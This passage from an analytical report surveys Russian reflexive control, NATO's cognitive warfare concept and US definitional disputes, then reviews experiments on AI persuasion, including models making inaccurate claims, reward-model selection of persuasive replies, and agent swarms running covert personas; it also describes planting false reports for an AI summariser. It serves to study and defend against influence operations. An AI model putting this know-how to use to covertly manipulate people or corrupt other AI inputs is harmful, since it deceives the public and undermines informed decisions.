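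In an invented example, B has one reserve brigade to defend both a capital and a port. B would lose 10 points if the capital fell and 6 if the port fell. If the brigade is in the right place, B loses nothing. B's expected loss is the probability that the brigade is in the wrong place multiplied by the points B would lose if the other place fell.

| B's estimate that A will attack the capital | Expected loss if the brigade guards the capital | Expected loss if it guards the port | B's choice |
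|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 | Capital |
| 20% | 4.8 | 2 | Port |

A intends to attack the capital. B at first thinks the capital and the port are equally likely targets and guards the capital, so the attack would fail. A therefore holds a noisy landing exercise near the port and hides its preparations elsewhere. This deception lowers B's estimate of the probability of an attack on the capital. Once the estimate falls below 37.5 per cent, B correctly calculates from this distorted figure that it should send the brigade to the port.

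A could also try to change B's goals. If B believed that it would lose 12 points by losing the port, it would guard the port even if its estimate stayed at 50 per cent. An American classification that Thomas reproduces treats these as different techniques, one giving the opponent a false image of the situation and the other creating a goal for it.

Lefebvre's colleagues preferred to use game theory to find a plan that works whatever the enemy does. If A gains what B loses, A could choose its target at random, attacking the capital three times in eight, and gain 3.75 points on average wherever B puts the brigade. With reflexive control, A could gain 10 points, but it gets nothing if B sees through the exercise and guards the capital. F. Chausov, a Russian naval officer, proposed in 1999 that commanders measure this risk as the gap between the result a plan guarantees and the result they expect.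 For A's reflexive control plan, the gap is 10 points.

B may also be thinking about A. In 1995, Colonel S. Leonenko graded commanders by how far they take this into account. A commander who ignores the enemy's reasoning has a "degree of reflex" of zero. The degree is one for a commander who models the enemy but assumes the enemy is not doing the same, and two for a commander who allows for the enemy modelling him too. A suspicious B might treat the exercise at the port as a sign that the capital is in danger. The side with the higher degree should have the advantage, but neither side in a real war can be sure how many steps ahead the other is thinking.

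Major General M. D. Ionov turned the theory into a checklist of four methods for commanders: pressuring the enemy with threats or shows of force, giving them false information about the situation, interfering with their decision procedure, and changing how much time they have to decide. One way he suggests to interfere with the decision procedure is to publish a deliberately distorted doctrine, which is a good reason not to take any published Russian text on this subject at face value.

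### The invasion of 2022 as a test

De Kievit argues that Russia prepared its 2022 invasion of Ukraine much as the example describes. From April 2021 it massed troops around the country and called the build-up an exercise. Early in 2022 it sent loaded amphibious ships from the Baltic to the Black Sea through the English Channel and the Bosporus, in full view of NATO, although moving the troops overland to Crimea would have been more discreet. De Kievit thinks Moscow wanted Kyiv to expect a limited attack in the south-east. Ukraine did station its best units near the Donbas, the eastern region where it had been fighting Russian-backed separatists since 2014, and Russian troops outnumbered the defenders around Kyiv by twelve to one.

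Ukraine held Kyiv anyway. Russia had also tried to dissuade Ukrainians from fighting at all, and failed completely. State media had portrayed President Volodymyr Zelensky as a Nazi and a drug addict. Putin urged Ukrainian officers to turn on their government, and bot farms sent similar texts to lower ranks. But the Ukrainian army had so many volunteers that it turned some away for lack of weapons. Russia had sent riot police forward with its combat units, apparently to keep order in a captured capital, which suggests that its planners believed their own picture of Ukrainian opinion.

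The deployment to the Donbas is weaker evidence for reflexive control than it looks. After eight years of fighting there, Ukraine had good reason to keep its best units in the east even without Russian deception. To show reflexive control, an analyst would need evidence that Ukrainian commanders would otherwise have moved those units elsewhere.

### Mental war

Reflexive control aims to influence a choice that someone will make within hours or weeks. In March 2021 Andrei Ilnitsky, an adviser to Russia's defence minister, described a much slower "mental war" in an interview with the military magazine *Arsenal Otechestva*. According to SecurityLab's repost of his remarks, *The Global Internet War for Mentality*, classical wars destroy soldiers and cyberwars destroy infrastructure, while mental war destroys a society's self-consciousness and changes its "civilizational" basis. Ilnitsky accused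 the West of waging mental war against Russia.

The idea resembles the slower of Zeng Huafeng's tactics, such as cutting off historical memory. Shtepa (2021), in *Advisor to Russian Defense Minister Warns of ‘Mental War’*, illustrates the time scale with 1917 and 1991, when the Russian and then the Soviet empire collapsed. Shtepa also notes, which is awkward for the theory, that many Russians themselves wanted their country to become more like the rest of the developed world in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

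*Information Warfare in a Multipolar World*, by the Russian academics Bazavluk and Kovalev (2025), places mental war on the psychological side of information confrontation and cognitive warfare, NATO's term, on the technical side. It argues that anyone can infer a mental war from its results, because if one nation's traits appear in another, a "mental intrusion" has taken place. This standard makes the theory almost impossible to disprove, since a generation of Russians who learned English and listened to rock music would be evidence of an attack even if nobody had planned one.

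The difference in time scale also makes attempts to change a country's values harder to measure than reflexive control. A commander who tries reflexive control can find out whether the enemy brigade moved, but a change in values may take decades, and by then schools, migration, economic growth and much else will also have changed the country.

### What Russian military writers say about AI

The Russian military texts that Western analysts rely on, most of which predate ChatGPT, contain little about using AI to persuade people. The Russian Government text of 2011 calls for the most advanced technologies but does not mention AI. Thomas (2019), in *Russian Military Thought*, presents AI as a future opportunity.

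Russian officers who wrote about computers in the 1990s often focused on how to deceive them. Leonenko argued that a computer could help a commander spot a deception by checking data faster, but might be easier to fool than a person because it lacks intuition. Leonenko therefore wanted reflexive control to work against reconnaissance and weapons-guidance systems as well as people. De Kievit gives a recent example from 2022, when Russia flew decoys over Ukraine and air defence crews who fired at them wasted ammunition and revealed their positions to Russian aircraft.

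Two civilian academics, Bazavluk and Kovalev, go further and call AI both a resource and a weapon. They say it can generate and adapt information on a new scale and help manage “mass consciousness”. But they published in an international relations journal, and their article does not show what the armed forces plan.

AI has an obvious use in reflexive control. In 1963 Lefebvre proposed a computer system with one unit to simulate the adversary's decisions. A language model might now be able to run that simulation, if it can imitate a particular opponent well enough. Russian state media and covert networks have already started using language models, without a published theory to guide them.

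### Defence against a Western attack

Russian authors usually describe information war as something the West does to Russia. Pynnöniemi notes in *Information-psychological warfare in Russian security strategy* that protivoborstvo literally means "counter-struggle". The usual English translations lose the suggestion that Russia is only responding. Russian academic and popular books discuss Western operations at length but seldom mention Russia's own. A 1983 Soviet textbook likewise claimed that only imperialist countries waged psychological warfare, because the Soviet Union had historical truth on its side.

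Current Russian writing describes an enormous threat. Bazavluk and Kovalev cite the military analyst A. A. Bartosh, who believes that Washington plans to break up Russia, then take control of China, then extend its influence over India. In 2018 a commission of Russia's upper house of parliament reported on foreign interference in the country's affairs. According to Pynnöniemi, the interference it counted included foreign money for Russian charities, foreign ideas in educational programmes and the politicisation of sporting events.

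Some of this fear comes from experience. According to a former Kremlin adviser whom Wilde and Sherman quote, Russia's generals left the first Chechen war, in the mid-1990s, believing that the Chechens had beaten them in the contest over information. Press reports of soldiers killing civilians had damaged President Boris Yeltsin at home, and officials blamed the media. The uprisings in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004 then persuaded many Russian officials that the West could bring down governments with information. OSW's *Capturing minds and reshaping the world* (2025), a Polish study, traces the current claim that Russia is the victim of a Western conspiracy back over centuries.

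Some Russian writers who believe that the West is attacking Russia also discuss offensive action by Russia. The political scientist A. V. Manoylo, whom Bazavluk and Kovalev cite, describes manipulative strategies and recommends that Russia adopt similar ones. Bazavluk and Kovalev propose Russia's move from defensive to offensive action as a subject for further research.

### How much the theory explains

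Western analysts disagree about whether all this amounts to a system. Bugayova and Stepanenko (2025) argue that it does in *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare*, written for the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. They think the Kremlin wants more than its army can win and makes up the difference by getting other governments to accept its premises. For example, a government that believes Russia will inevitably win in Ukraine can conclude by its own reasoning that sending more weapons is pointless. They trace this method to reflexive control and find that the Kremlin has used the same narratives for decades. Stories about Ukrainian separatism that it promoted in 2004 helped prepare the ground for its operations in 2014 and 2022. Bugayova and Stepanenko therefore advise governments to reject the premises instead of rebutting each false story. They concede that Russian operations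 regularly fail or even backfire.

Wilde and Sherman doubt that any unified theory exists. In their view, Russia's leaders care above all about staying in power, and fight abroad mainly because they believe opposition at home comes from abroad. One example is the KGB's campaign against the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn in the mid-1970s, in which three directorates ran at least twenty operations and achieved little. They also warn that treating the United States as Moscow's main target exaggerates Russian power and feeds Russian insecurity.

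Bugayova and Stepanenko, like Wilde and Sherman, call cognitive warfare a way of governing Russia. The two accounts differ most over how much of it is planned. The KGB's persistence against Solzhenitsyn fits Wilde and Sherman's account better, because a strategist weighing effort against results would have stopped much sooner. The reuse of the same stories over many years fits Bugayova and Stepanenko's account, though a government with fixed fears might repeat itself without any master plan.

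Reflexive control can explain too much. A paper from the NATO Defense College describes it as one of two foundations of Russia's “renewed” military thinking, alongside the Soviet theory of deep operations. But the lists that Thomas collected include camouflage, ultimatums, weapons tests and a basketball player's feint. If all of these count, almost any war will seem to confirm the theory, whoever fights it. Many Russians apply the idea just as broadly, regarding Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for space-based missile defence, as American reflexive control that tricked the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. Wilde and Sherman see such paranoia as a natural result of the theory, since people who believe they can steer an enemy's decisions will suspect the enemy of steering theirs.

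Apparent successes may also be due more to the target than to the theory. An earlier report, the Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine*, concluded that Moscow had mostly persuaded Western leaders to stay out, which they already wanted to do, and that determined leaders would not have been persuaded.

Western readers have mistaken Russian texts for systematic doctrine before. Mark Galeotti coined the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" for the supposed master plan of Russia's chief of the general staff, then later apologised because no such doctrine existed.

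A strong case would need evidence that planners intended to produce a particular decision and that the target would otherwise have decided differently. Thomas's closest example is from October 1993, when opponents of Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building in Moscow. Security officers staged a radio conversation about storming the building and killing the speaker of parliament, and let protesters capture a police communications post where they could hear it. Within minutes, the speaker and another leader came out and told the crowd to seize the television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them. The story closely fits Lefebvre's definition, but Thomas's source for it was a police lieutenant.

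## NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept and the missing American definition

NATO has an approved document devoted to cognitive warfare, and the PLA has published no equivalent. The United States had not publicly defined the term by September 2026, although Congress wanted a definition by 31 March.

### From an innovation hub to an approved concept

The idea of cognitive warfare entered NATO through Allied Command Transformation, the command in Norfolk, Virginia, that prepares the alliance for future wars. Du Cluzel wrote about it for the command's innovation hub in 2020, and France hosted NATO's first scientific meeting on the subject in June 2021. That year NATO also produced the Warfighting Capstone Concept, a long-term plan for its forces with "cognitive superiority" as one of five priorities. To help carry out the plan, the Military Committee, NATO's most senior military body, ordered a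 concept for cognitive warfare.

NATO changed its definition of cognitive warfare while drafting the concept. In May 2023 it described cognitive warfare as “activities conducted in synchronization with other Instruments of Power” to affect attitudes and behaviour. The exploratory concept, a working version from the same year, used almost the same words. NATO Allied Command Transformation expected to deliver the final text by summer 2024, but *Bias Vs. Bots*, an article on officer training, quotes a version dated 18 June 2025. That version defines cognitive warfare as “the fight for cognitive superiority”.

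360isr disputes the change in *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, citing the word "activities" in the 2023 text as proof that cognitive warfare is something a military does. The newer definition doesn't settle the matter, because its second sentence says the fight consists of “deliberate, synchronized military and non-military activities”. Whether cognitive warfare is an activity or a contest matters mostly for organisation, because NATO can assign an activity to one staff, while a contest involves all of them.

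The Chief Scientist's report also came out in 2025. In 2026 NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn published *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare*, in which three researchers try to say exactly what a cognitive attack damages. NATO accredits the centre, but it is not part of NATO's command structure.

The Concept takes effect only as NATO writes it into doctrine, which it has begun to do. NATO recently moved its doctrine on psychological operations into the strategic communications family, despite resistance. According to Krewson and Clarke, that doctrine is the first publication in the family to cite the Concept by name.

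| Text | Issued by | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory concept (2023) | Allied Command Transformation | Working version, open to revision |
| Cognitive Warfare Concept (2025) | NATO's two strategic commands | Approved concept, below doctrine |
| Chief Scientist's report (2025) | NATO's science organisation | Research advice, not NATO's position |
| *Ontological Foundations* (2026) | Cyber defence centre, Tallinn | Theory by three researchers |
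| Psychological operations doctrine | NATO, with its members' agreement | Doctrine |

### What the Concept asks allies to do

*The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* (Krewson, 2025) argues that the Concept requires member states to include cognitive warfare in doctrine, training and operational plans, fund influence capabilities and behavioural science, and have their armed forces work with civilian institutions. Krewson includes civilian institutions because the armed forces are a hard target and the society around them is a soft one. An adversary who can turn voters against a deployment does not need to defeat it militarily. In its 2024 outline, NATO Allied Command Transformation also promised to include cognitive warfare in defence planning and wargames, and to advise on the responsible use of AI.

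Much of the visible work so far is in education. The NATO Defense College lists education as one way to carry out the Concept, and in June 2026 the heads of allied military colleges held a conference on the human mind as a battlespace, according to Aspenia Online. More than 20 nations, led by Poland and non-member Austria, planned to publish a guide to countering cognitive warfare by the end of 2026. Students may be overconfident about their own resistance to it. Krewson recalls that at a NATO simulation event in 2023, most national representatives said their country needed to address cognitive warfare, but very few felt vulnerable to it themselves.

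*Bias Vs. Bots* shows what such training might look like. In its proposed exercise, officers plan a humanitarian evacuation while receiving altered maps, conflicting reports and fake posts from supposed decision-makers. At "cognitive checkpoints" during planning, they must ask which assumptions they rely on and what else could explain the reports. They then have 30 minutes to decide. The article also warns against relying too much on who benefits from a piece of information, since someone may benefit from a story without having planted it. The course exists only as a design, so nobody knows yet whether it improves decisions.

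### Protecting decisions and gaining an advantage

NATO Allied Command Transformation says on its web page that the aim is to “gain, maintain and protect cognitive advantage”, which covers both defence and offence.

To protect their own judgement, allies need to detect hostile campaigns, check staff decisions for manipulation and build resilience, which NATO defines as the capacity to “anticipate, prepare, withstand and recover quickly from cognitive attacks”. Krewson's main example of a failed defence is the response to the August 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Russian media and diplomats spread doubts about who was responsible and whether the footage was genuine. Washington then backed away from air strikes and accepted a deal brokered by Russia. Krewson blames the campaign for delaying a response, but the false claims about Iraqi weapons ten years earlier had already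 made Western publics wary, and Britain's parliament voted against taking part. As with reflexive control, the claim depends on what Washington would have done without the campaign.

Gaining an advantage can mean understanding a situation faster than the enemy does or making the enemy understand it less well. In 2022 Ukraine repeatedly announced that it would retake Kherson, in the south. Russia moved troops there from the Kharkiv region, in the north-east, where Ukraine then attacked with at least six brigades and recaptured about 6,000 square kilometres. This is better evidence of influence than Russia's attempt to mislead Kyiv earlier that year, because the Russian troops moved after the announcements. The announcements weren't pure bluff, though, since Ukraine later recaptured Kherson as well.

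The Chief Scientist's report is unclear about whether NATO wants to conduct cognitive warfare or only defend against it. It says NATO's research studies take “a purely defensive posture”, but its foreword calls for investment in the ability to “defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare”. One of the three functions it recommends is to degrade adversaries' ability to influence allied populations. That could mean exposing fake accounts, which most people would call defence, or confusing the officers who run them.

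Krewson and Clarke propose making the division explicit, with a "Sovereign Shield", under which each country's civilian institutions protect its own public, and an "Alliance Sword", under which NATO's military contests the adversary's information space. Member governments would agree on limits in advance, so commanders could act without asking for consensus each time. NATO already works this way in the air, where its council does not meet to approve every interception over the Baltic.

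They argue for going on the offensive partly by comparing two poisonings. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain quickly published intelligence identifying Russian military intelligence as the culprit, and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers. After Alexander Litvinenko was murdered in London in 2006, Britain took nearly a decade to release what it knew, and no coalition formed. Early disclosure probably helped in 2018, but Russia had also annexed Crimea between the two poisonings, which made many governments readier to act against it.

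### What the Chief Scientist's report says about AI

The Chief Scientist's report treats AI mainly as a way to extend the reach of old methods. It describes cognitive warfare as the convergence of psychological, information and cyber operations with advances in AI and machine learning. It mentions deepfakes as a new form of deception but doesn't examine which tasks particular kinds of AI model do well.

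A less familiar claim is that cognitive warfare can target "artificial" cognition as well as human minds. If a headquarters uses a language model to summarise thousands of local news reports, an enemy could plant false reports among them and change the commander's understanding of the situation, even if no officer read the planted reports. In the 1990s, Leonenko had a similar worry about commanders' computers.

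The report calls for research in seven fields. Four cover how people make sense of ambiguous events, what effects attackers seek, how attackers operate, and which technologies help them. The other three are neuroscience, psychology, and social and cultural science. By April 2025, NATO's science organisation had set up 20 projects involving 26 allied and partner nations, but only six were open to the public. One examines AI for monitoring, assistance and automation. Others deal with social media simulators, warning signs in cyberspace, and ethics and law.

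In a commentary on the report, Giordano is more specific about AI, writing that it can divide a population into small groups, adjust stories as people react to them, and invent experts to support those stories. Similar methods can help defenders find coordinated accounts. A map of who repeats a hostile story, for example, would help a defender trace the network behind it, but would also show an attacker whom to approach next. Giordano therefore wants legal limits on such tools as well as permanent warning centres.

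### What Congress asked for

HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee found that the Pentagon lacked “strategic clarity” on the subject. The committee also complained that the department often confuses information warfare, information operations, cyberwarfare, cognitive warfare and influence operations.

The demand that accompanied the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, called on the Secretary of War (the defence secretary's current title) to define cognitive warfare, relate it to existing doctrine, say which organisations are responsible for it, and assess the value of "narrative intelligence". Narrative intelligence is intelligence about the story an adversary is trying to build.

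Commentators describe the demand as a requirement of the act itself. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) also cites the committee's report on the bill, which the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* dates to 15 July 2025. Departments usually follow the instructions in such reports, but the reports are not law.

The Pentagon had published no definition of cognitive warfare by 9 September 2026, according to independent researcher Robert Green's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Green's claim covers only public definitions, so the department may have answered Congress privately.

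Congress is now working on the 2027 act. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *S. 4784* (2026) includes a section headed “Report on emerging technology and cognitive warfare”. Representative Kat Cammack's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require a strategy against foreign influence in the cognitive domain, including an assessment of the Pentagon's capabilities and gaps.

The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO En Bloc 1*, a package of amendments, would have the Secretary of War decide whether information is a domain of warfare. It would also replace “Military information support operations” with “Psychological and Cognitive Warfare” in the legal list of special operations activities. If that change passed before the Pentagon settled on a definition, special operations forces would have a legal mission without defined limits.

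### Three competing definitions

Americans who use the term don't always have the same target in mind. Livieratos writes in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative that the targets in conventional war are mostly enemy combatants, above all commanders. *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”*, a literature survey, found that most Western theorists focus instead on the manipulation of civilians through social media.

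The Pentagon could adopt NATO's definition, as two retired US Army officers and a retired Navy officer (Cleveland, Brookes and Maxwell) urged in January 2026. They favor it because it treats psychological operations, cyber operations and other activities as means within a larger contest, and because allies already use it.

The *Small Wars Journal* article that cites the committee's report proposes defining cognitive warfare as “a sustained and adaptive contest over human decision-making”. Green finds that this definition gets the aim right but leaves out the method. Green's own definition describes cognitive warfare as staying below the threshold of armed conflict and shaping a population's judgements “through the profiling of personal data”. The table applies the three definitions to four cases.

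| Case | NATO's definition | Decision-centred | Data-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's contradictory stories after Salisbury | Counts | Counts | Counts only if personal profiles guided them |
| A wartime feint that makes a general move troops | Counts | Counts if part of a sustained contest | Doesn't count |
| Theft of a government personnel database | Counts only if meant for influence | Counts only if meant for influence | Counts as preparation |
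| AI-written messages fitted to each voter's profile | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The choice of definition would also affect which organizations are involved. Under NATO's definition, almost any part of the armed forces might be. The decision-centred definition would require a unit to show that its opponent decided differently, whereas many practitioners now measure only whether an audience's mood changed. Green's definition would bring in agencies that protect privacy and review foreign investment. One of Green's examples is a robot toy whose app let a third party in China collect children's locations without their parents' consent. Green argues that a 14-year-old profiled today may one day be an intelligence analyst.

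The data-centred definition would draw a model provider's attention to customers who want to sort thousands of people by their fears, even if those customers never ask the model to write a message. But it would exclude much of what people already call cognitive warfare, including the Salisbury stories if Russia aimed them at everyone. NATO's definition, by contrast, is so broad that it may not clear up the confusion the Senate committee complained about.

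### Is the concept too broad?

According to ComplexDiscovery, Deppe and Schaal found that NATO's exploratory concept of cognitive warfare overlaps with hybrid threats, foreign information manipulation and older ideas of information warfare, which makes it hard to study with evidence. For example, all four concepts would fit an attack in which hackers cut the power to a city while fake accounts blame the mayor. Deppe and Schaal use the term "conceptual stretching" for applying a concept to more and more cases until it no longer distinguishes between them.

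Krewson and Clarke reply that "hybrid" describes how an attacker combines tools, whereas "cognitive" describes the attacker's aim. The attack was cognitive as well as hybrid if the hackers wanted residents to lose confidence in the city's government, but only hybrid if they just wanted to disable the power network. Commanders can apply this test to their own plans, but outside investigators seldom have evidence of intent.

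The Tallinn paper offers a different answer by listing what a cognitive attack damages. Its authors name five things that hold an institution or a society together:

- standards for what counts as true
- an order of values
- a sense of who belongs
- trust in institutions
- a common picture of the future

Damage to one of these five things can spread to the others, until people can still do their own jobs but can no longer make decisions together. The paper calls this "cognitive decoherence". It recommends strengthening all five in advance instead of waiting to detect an attack, on the view that victims experience the change as their own thinking.

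This is more precise about the target, but the paper concedes that it has no way to measure it yet. If victims can't notice an attack, the attack is also hard to distinguish from a society changing its mind, a problem shared by the Russian theory of mental war. Deppe and Schaal's objection therefore still stands for anyone who wants to count or compare cases. It matters less to a commander who only wants bombers, hackers and press officers to plan together.

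### Citizens' minds as a battlefield

*NATO's Strategic Recalibration in the Cognitive Era* (Perrone, 2026) describes a shift from controlling the flow of information to influencing how people interpret reality. This is a worry for democracies, because defending a country against attacks on how its citizens think may seem to require monitoring their opinions. NATO's exploratory concept came close to this when it suggested that growing support for populism in some member states might be partly a result of successful cognitive attacks. Foreign money and propaganda may well help some parties, but voters also have their own reasons for supporting them. An alliance that treats those voters' choices as the result of enemy attacks is taking sides in domestic politics.

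Some arguments for the Concept strengthen this worry. Krewson writes that logical reasoning drives only 2 to 15 per cent of human thinking, while acknowledging that the figures are disputed. No accepted method exists for measuring such a share. A government that believed the figures could easily conclude that its citizens need management more than information.

Krewson argues that democracies can fight in this area under their own rules, as they do on land or at sea. Krewson and Clarke make this more concrete with the Shield, arguing that a military that polices its own people's beliefs has already given up the values it exists to defend. Green would also keep the American rules against military influence operations on US persons, and would protect the public by teaching people to recognise manipulation and keeping their data out of foreign hands.

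Civilian control addresses the concern that soldiers would police opinion, but a civilian ministry can also mistake dissent for foreign manipulation. Green's approach of securing personal data avoids more of this problem because it doesn't require the government to judge what anyone believes.

Krewson and Clarke want NATO to compete abroad with true statements under its own name. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the right to receive information “regardless of frontiers”, and ask why democracies are more willing to bomb a society than to post messages to it. They would allow deception only against military opponents. But their rule against posing as someone else applies only to “audiences entitled to our name”. They don't say which foreign civilians qualify, so the rule might let NATO send true messages to some of them from accounts that hide its involvement.

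## Which model capabilities the doctrines assume, and which have been shown

Whether operators spread lies or send true messages from disguised accounts, they have to learn what an audience thinks, write in its language, answer replies and find out whether anything changed. Chinese, Russian and NATO writers expect AI to take over much of this work, but they seldom say how well a model would have to do it. Current models write, converse and sort text well enough for most of what these writers describe. Profiling an audience, reaching it and measuring the effect depend more on data and platform access than on the model. Nobody has shown that a model can steer a commander's decision.

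### Nine assumed abilities

In the table, "stated" means at least one author says AI or computers could do the task. "Inferred" means a method the authors describe would require that task. Most of the NATO entries describe how an enemy might use AI, not how NATO plans to use it.

| Ability | Chinese military writers | Russian writers | NATO writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring opinion at scale | Stated | Inferred | Stated |
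| Profiling people and groups | Stated | Inferred | Stated |
| Bulk writing in many languages | Stated | Stated, by civilian academics | Inferred |
| Persuasion in conversation | Stated | Absent | Inferred |
| Synthetic images, voice and video | Stated | Inferred | Stated |
| Long-running personas run by agents | Stated | Absent | Inferred |
| Measuring effects and adjusting | Stated | Inferred | Stated |
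| Simulating an opponent's decisions | Inferred | Stated | Inferred |
| Corrupting what other AI systems read | Inferred | Stated, for military computers | Stated |

The Chinese column is the fullest because Li Bicheng and Chen Changxiao each described the whole process, from reading public opinion to adjusting the next message. Its weakest entry, on corrupting other AI systems, rests on the Special Competitive Studies Project's finding that Chinese authors discuss language models as future targets. The Russian entries rest on older material, mainly Lefebvre's 1963 proposal for a computer that simulates the adversary and Leonenko's interest in fooling military computers.

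### Writing and conversation

Models could write passable propaganda before ChatGPT existed. *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes an experiment in which 8,221 US respondents found articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, nearly as convincing as real covert propaganda from Russia or Iran. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which AI-written messages shifted opinions even on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

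A military unit that only wants single persuasive messages, the equivalent of leaflets, can use a small open-weight model. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared messages from 24 models in an experiment with 25,982 US adults, and found that each increase in model size added less persuasiveness than the one before.

Conversation persuades people more than a single message does. The largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.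 The paper also reports the starting point for each gain.

| Change | Effect before (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of its 200-word message | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Adding a reward model to open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
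| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

A reward model is a second model that scores possible replies. This one had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion, and the system sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. Selecting replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so an operator who wanted to hide everything from providers would need an open-weight substitute.

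The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims, but they also made more false ones. Across the experiment, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimate that combining every method would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a Llama model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more convincing. Krewson and Clarke want NATO to compete with true statements. If NATO used a model for this and told it to be as convincing as possible, someone would have to check every message.

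Opinions about candidates are harder to change. In an experiment published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chats raised support for the candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had firm views on it. The researchers ran similar tests around national elections in Canada and Poland. Across countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

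The peacetime aims in Chinese newspaper essays, such as destroying trust in a government, are probably more like changing someone's mind about Trump than about psychedelics. The smaller effect, the one for Trump, is therefore the better guide to them.

Newer models have also been more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. Ordinary survey workers shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The models shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

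The models won by volume, replying in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. A covert persona would have to give up the same advantage, because an account posing as a Taiwanese parent would look like a machine if it produced three hundred words in a second. The operator would still have something close to a champion debater in as many discussions as it liked, at very low cost.

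Persuading people to act is a different task from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which models urged participants to sign real petitions and donate money. In the second experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already had. Signing a petition takes little effort, so the result is weaker evidence that models could persuade people to desert or join a riot.

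### What profiles add

Chen Changxiao's six-stage method begins with a portrait of each user, so tests of personalisation are directly relevant to it. In the *Science* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Other versions also used nine facts about the participant, such as age, ideology and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no version increased it by more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

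Tailoring can only help if different people respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute this, although most still think targeted messages work. The *Science* experiment did not test all the data the Chinese authors want to use, such as shopping records, travel habits and a person's current mood. Those data might help more, but knowing a person's opinion, reasons and party added less than a point, so there is little reason to expect purchase records to make a large difference.

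Profiles may be more useful for deciding whom to approach than what to say. The petition experiments suggest that someone who wants people to act should look for those who already sympathise, and finding them depends on data. The Special Competitive Studies Project cites a July 2024 court filing in which the US Justice Department said that TikTok had stored users' views on subjects such as abortion and gun control, and that employees in China could see the data. A list of users and their views would help an operator even if their model were mediocre, and a better model can't replace it.

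### Personas and swarms

Li Bicheng's design calls for many online personas that steer opinion in the same direction. Western researchers call a similar system a swarm. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. The paper warns about what existing techniques could do in combination and doesn't report an experiment.

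*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from other uses of AI to run many accounts, and ranks AI-enabled systems on four levels. At the top level, the agents change their own intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves. By this standard, an officer who asks ChatGPT to write posts for a dozen accounts is using an assistant rather than a swarm.

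Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would coordinate without being told how. On a simulated platform modelled on Twitter, ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to forty others for 50 rounds. The researchers ran each of three versions three times:

- In the first, the ten agents knew only their goal.
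- In the second, they also knew who their teammates were.
- In the third, they met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, which a separate agent combined into a plan.

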